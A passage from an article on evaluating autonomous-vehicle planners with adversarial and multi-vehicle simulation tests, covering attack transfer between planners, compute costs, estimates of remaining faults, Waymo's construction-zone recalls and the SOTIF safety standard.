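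A run without a crash is also ambiguous, because the SUT may have handled the attack well or the attack may never have happened. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks first whether the intended encounter took place, and then separately scores how the driving policy responded. The invented example below shows how much this distinction can matter.

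| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs with the intended encounter | 40 | 90 |
| Crashes | 20 | 27 |
| Crashes per run | 20% | 27% |
| Crashes per encounter | 50% | 30% |

Method B causes more crashes per run because it brings about the encounter more reliably, but Method A's encounters are harder for the SUT to handle. A single success rate doesn't separate these two effects.

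Rong and colleagues' own method adjusts traffic during the test so that the planned encounter still happens, without training an adversary. In a left-turn test, for example, an oncoming car should reach the junction just as the vehicle under test turns. At every step, a program predicts whether the two will still meet and if any third car will get in the way. If the plan is failing, the program changes the oncoming car's speed or route, or gives its role to another car. With two rule-based driving policies, this method produced the intended encounter in three out of three cases for each of the six scenario types. A scripted method produced it in only one out of three for red-light running, left turns and cut-ins. The samples are tiny, but the result fits the example at the start, where early braking made the scripted cut-in harmless.

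A fair ranking of the methods would need to use the same SUT, simulator, definition of failure and total computing time, including training. It should also include random traffic as a baseline, because Giamattei and colleagues found that a learned test generator's apparent lead over random testing came from how the code counted collisions.

### Does an adversary work on another planner?

A developer who has trained an adversary against one planner will want to reuse it on the next. To measure how well this works, let *f_ij* be the failure rate of planner *j* against an adversary trained on planner *i*, and let *f_0j* be the planner's failure rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The share of the adversary's effect that transfers is

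$$T_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij} - f_{0j}}{f_{jj} - f_{0j}}$$

Suppose a planner fails in 15% of ordinary runs, 45% of runs against an adversary trained against it, and 25% of runs against an adversary trained on another planner. Then *T* is (25 − 15)/(45 − 15), or a third. Dividing 25 by 45 would give 56%, but that counts failures that would happen in ordinary runs anyway.

None of the experiments on learned background drivers described so far provides all three numbers. Nie and colleagues came closest. They trained an adversary against one planner and found that it also lowered the scores of five others, on average by a little over half as much as it lowered the first planner's. But they did not train a separate adversary for each of the five, so the smaller drop could mean either that the attack transferred badly or that those planners were harder to attack.

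*Challenger* (2025), which presents a generator of realistic driving videos, describes running several driving systems in recorded scenarios where another system had failed. A substantial portion of the scenarios made those systems crash as well. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to build a shared test library, but choosing scenarios where one system failed also favors those that are hard for any driver, including some that no driver could survive. The standard for transfer was also generous, since a scenario counted if the second system crashed in at least one of its samples.

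Results conflict on whether a camera attack tuned against one driving model also works on others. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests a fixed pattern added to every camera frame, tuned against one of four driving models and applied unchanged to the other three. The pattern had almost no effect on models with a different architecture and a partial effect on models from the same family. But *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports strong transfer between three driving models that combine vision and language. On a scale where a printed patch scores 1 against its own model, patches averaged 0.815 against the other models at a crosswalk and 0.833 on a highway. The paper attributes the strong transfer mainly to similar image-processing components.

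Neither result carries over directly to hostile drivers, which do not exploit pixels. Shared parts are the likely reason that two planners would fail against the same hostile driver. Two planners that use the same prediction module, for example, may both overlook a car drifting in from two lanes away. But planners with little in common can also share a weakness. Cai and colleagues found that a neural network and a rule-based driver both reacted to an oncoming car only once it was in their path.

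By the same reasoning, an adversary should transfer well to the next version of the planner it was trained on, since most of the code is unchanged, although attacks on a repaired fault will stop working. Version changes also complicate road testing. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its record may come partly from a system that no longer exists.

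### Retraining against a full driving stack

Dual-DM trained against a simple planner that needs little computation. A full driving stack also runs prediction, routing and control, and often perception, which makes each training run slower. Published work on learned adversaries seldom reports how much computation it takes to retrain against such a system, but a different kind of test provides a rough figure.

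*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating and running each scenario took 76 to 92 seconds with Baidu Apollo, an industrial-scale open-source driving system. With FrenetiX, a lighter motion planner, it took 27 to 34 seconds for at most 20 seconds of simulated traffic. Dual-DM's adversarial stage took 90,000 rounds. If each round took as long as one of these scenarios, the stage would take 79 to 96 days on one machine with Apollo, or 28 to 35 days with FrenetiX.

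The estimate could be several times too high or too low. Each Apollo scenario ran two to five copies of the software, and its timing included converting files, so running one copy should be faster. A Dual-DM run along the full 2.4 kilometres would last longer. A company with a hundred machines could still finish in about a day, but a university group might have to wait months, and the developers would probably have changed the software by then.

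Testers can avoid some of this computation by doing most of the training against a surrogate that runs faster than the SUT. ADV-0's shortcut compares candidate paths with a few recorded runs instead of simulating each one, which would save even more time with a slow SUT. Rong and colleagues' orchestration needs no training against the SUT, but someone has to specify the encounter first, so it is better suited to checking a known danger than to discovering a new one.

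### How many failures remain

If a test finds 400 failures, they may all come from one fault, and the count gives little indication of how many faults remain. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo's planner by fuzzing, which means repeatedly altering test inputs and keeping those that seem closest to a failure. Their 20,635 tests detected 520 hazardous behaviours. The researchers sorted these into 156 distinct cases using messages from inside the planner, then traced them to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared.

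The number of failures from each cause is a poor guide to its importance.

| Root cause | Hazardous behaviours |
|---|---|
| Cannot complete a turn at an intersection | 88 |
| Gets stuck or crashes while borrowing a neighbouring lane | 68 |
| Keeps changing its target during an emergency pull-over | 65 |
| Hits a car that cuts in | 20 |
| Hits a stopped car | 2 |

In the last case, Apollo detected the stopped car reliably at about 20 metres and needed only 6.5 metres to stop. It crashed because the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented full braking. Two failures in more than 20,000 tests revealed this fault, which developers would want to fix.

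Only four of the fifteen causes involved collisions. In the other eleven, the car got stuck, did not reach its destination or failed to carry out an emergency stop or pull-over. An adversary trained only to cause crashes would not have been rewarded for finding these. In one case, which did not require a background driver, the planner failed to make a necessary lane change because it measured the lane centres as 3.88 metres apart, above its limit of 3.80.

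The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before:

$$P_{new} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of observations and *n₁* is the number of types seen exactly once. Dual-DM's 20 three-car scenarios began in 16 different position patterns, so between 12 and 15 of those patterns appeared only once. The chance that the next three-car scenario would begin in a new pattern was therefore about 60% to 75%, so the test was far from covering even the attacks that Dual-DM itself could generate.

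The formula can also underestimate the chance of finding new causes of failure. Every root cause in Kim and colleagues' list appeared at least twice, so *n₁* is 0 and the estimated chance of finding a new cause is zero. That estimate applies, at most, to more tests of the same kind. Each test had only one other car, and the researchers used 30 of the 80 possible transitions between Apollo's traffic situations. The formula also assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same process, but a fuzzer returns to inputs that nearly caused a failure. A learning adversary violates this assumption even more, because it repeats whatever causes failures.

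Clusters of similar trajectories have the same weakness as position patterns, because they sort failures by the traffic rather than by the planner's mistake. For conventional software, code coverage shows more directly what the tests missed. Kim and colleagues' tests covered 83.63% of the functions in Apollo's planner and 63.22% of its decision outcomes, so more than a third of those outcomes never occurred. Code coverage doesn't help much with a neural-network planner, because nearly all the code runs on every input and the decisions depend on the network's weights.

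Adversaries also search for the most dangerous situations, on the assumption that a car that handles those will handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, because all four of the AI-based driving systems tested there also failed in cases that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in one or two types of scenario. The paper also cites earlier work in which a system passed a test, then failed it when the researchers rotated the arrangement of cars on the map without changing any distances or speeds. An adversary rewarded for ever smaller gaps will tend to miss such failures, while random or evenly spaced tests have a fair chance of finding them.

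In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) suggest another way to judge a set of scenarios, called mutation testing. Engineers insert errors into the software and count how many the tests detect. If an adversary exposes 15 of 20 planted errors, it misses at least some kinds. That 75% detection rate would apply to real faults only if the planted ones resembled them, which is hardest to achieve for faults the engineers haven't thought of.

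### When the neighbouring cars run the same software

Nearly all the tests so far surround one autonomous vehicle with simulated human drivers. In cities with large robotaxi fleets, the car in the next lane may be running the same software. In an example from Cavaleri and colleagues, a planner avoids a preprogrammed car but collides with a copy of itself when the starting points and destinations are unchanged. Each copy changes its plan in response to the other, and neither behaves as the other expected. The yielding crash in Wang and colleagues' merging tests had a similar cause, although only one of those cars was under test.

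Their system, EVITA, searches for such encounters with an evolutionary algorithm. Each scenario specifies where two or more copies of the SUT start, their destinations and sometimes their starting speeds or the timing of the traffic lights. The copies then drive themselves. EVITA counts an interaction when a copy significantly changes its planned path and another car, a traffic light or a sign probably explains the change. For FrenetiX, it measures the change by adding up the distances between the old and new planned positions:

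$$ED = \sum_{j} \lVert \hat{x}_{old}(t_j) - \hat{x}_{new}(t_j) \rVert$$

If the new plan puts the car 0.5, 1 and 2 metres from where the old plan had it at three successive moments, *ED* is 3.5 metres. EVITA compares this total with a threshold. The algorithm then gives higher scores to scenarios that have many interactions, a mix of interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios, and few vehicles, regardless of whether there is a crash.

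Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA, which searches for varied interactions, with DoppelTest, an earlier generator that also uses several copies of the SUT but searches directly for crashes and traffic violations. They sorted collisions into types by the combination of impact point, speed and angle. On a block of streets in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA found 53 Apollo collisions of 14 types, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types. With FrenetiX, EVITA found significantly more types than DoppelTest on the highway and suburban roads. Corso and colleagues likewise found more kinds of failure once they rewarded difference.

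DoppelTest covered slightly more kinds of interaction in the Apollo tests, so variety of interaction does not fully explain EVITA's lead there. EVITA usually needed fewer cars per scenario, which makes a failure easier to debug.

Tests like these make it easier to assign blame for a crash. If two copies of the SUT collide after a safe start, the fault almost certainly lies in the SUT or the simulator, whereas after a crash caused by a trained adversary, the engineer has to work out whether the SUT could have avoided it. EVITA's weakness is that it sets only how an encounter begins. No car is trained to provoke the others, and the experiments did not mix software from different developers.

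Cars that run the same software also make the same mistakes at the same time. In May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars made the same mistake on the same day. Feng and colleagues assume in their crash-rate estimates that background drivers choose their actions independently, which is doubtful for people and clearly wrong for a fleet with identical software.

### Failures at construction closures

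NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes that day and the events before it. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The stated cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, started updating their software on June 16 and began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

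The problem continued after the update. According to Sataua, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two further recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that the second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

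The background drivers in the table could not have found most of these failures. A Dual-DM car's grid contains only other vehicles, so its simulated world has no cones or closure signs. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions, and a car driving down an empty closed lane has plenty of space around it. A reward based on crashes or near-crashes would therefore have missed this kind of failure too.

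A designer could test part of this problem by adding a closed lane to the simulator and rewarding the adversary whenever the vehicle under test crossed the cones. A background car might then learn to brake or drift sideways until the planner steered the vehicle into the closed lane to avoid it. That would test the faulty priority described in the recall, but only after someone had thought of closures and modelled them. It would not test whether the cameras recognise a row of cones at night.

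The patrol cars are a harder case. Their movements are easy to copy because they are vehicles, but the right response also depends on what the car is and what its lights mean. Overtaking a slow car is often correct, unless it is a patrol car deliberately holding back traffic. An adversary that controls only speed and lane cannot create that difference.

Other failures do not depend on traffic. An earlier recall filed with NHTSA (2026) concerned Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. To find sensor faults and misread signs, testers need generators that change what the car perceives. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes applying the same perturbations first to the driving model alone, then to the car's hardware on a test bench, and finally to a real car on a public road. This shows whether a changed prediction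 leads to bad driving, though the road tests used one car on one route. Koren and colleagues' stress test partly combines the two approaches, since its adversary controls both pedestrians and sensor noise.

### Readiness for safety standards

Safety standards concern the whole range of conditions in which a car will drive. The main standard for these failures is ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise from how the driving function interacts with its surroundings, even when no part is broken. Birkemeyer and colleagues derive two requirements from it. The scenarios must represent all the conditions the car is designed for, along with foreseeable misuse, and they must reduce the number of unknown hazardous situations.

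A review of 159 articles published before 2023 concluded that no existing way of generating scenarios met both requirements. Methods that search for the worst case, including adversarial ones, were good at producing hazardous scenarios. But most needed information about a particular system under test, and they tended to exploit a few dangerous regions instead of exploring the full range of scenarios. Methods based on recorded driving were more realistic but limited by what the recordings contained.

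The review also sorted scenarios into five layers, from the shape of the road to the weather. Search methods concentrated on the fourth layer, moving road users. The third layer, temporary changes such as construction sites and road closures, had the least coverage on average. Waymo's cars failed in this kind of scenario three years later.

Birkemeyer and colleagues advised combining systematic coverage with a search for hazards. Kim and colleagues later did this by pairing Apollo's traffic situations with 32 types of behaviour based on another standard, ISO 34502, before the fuzzing began, but none of the 14 traffic situations defined in Apollo is a construction closure. Under SOTIF, developers must also show that the remaining risk is sufficiently small. They cannot do this by counting the failures an adversary finds, because nobody knows how many are left. The Michigan group's weighted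 crash rates can provide this evidence, but only for dangers that the traffic model includes.

SOTIF does not specify which scenarios are enough or how to measure the hazards that are still unknown. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that manufacturers therefore lack a clear rule for when the remaining risk is acceptable. Two developers could run the same adversary, find the same failures and repair them equally well, and still reach different decisions about whether the car is ready for the road.
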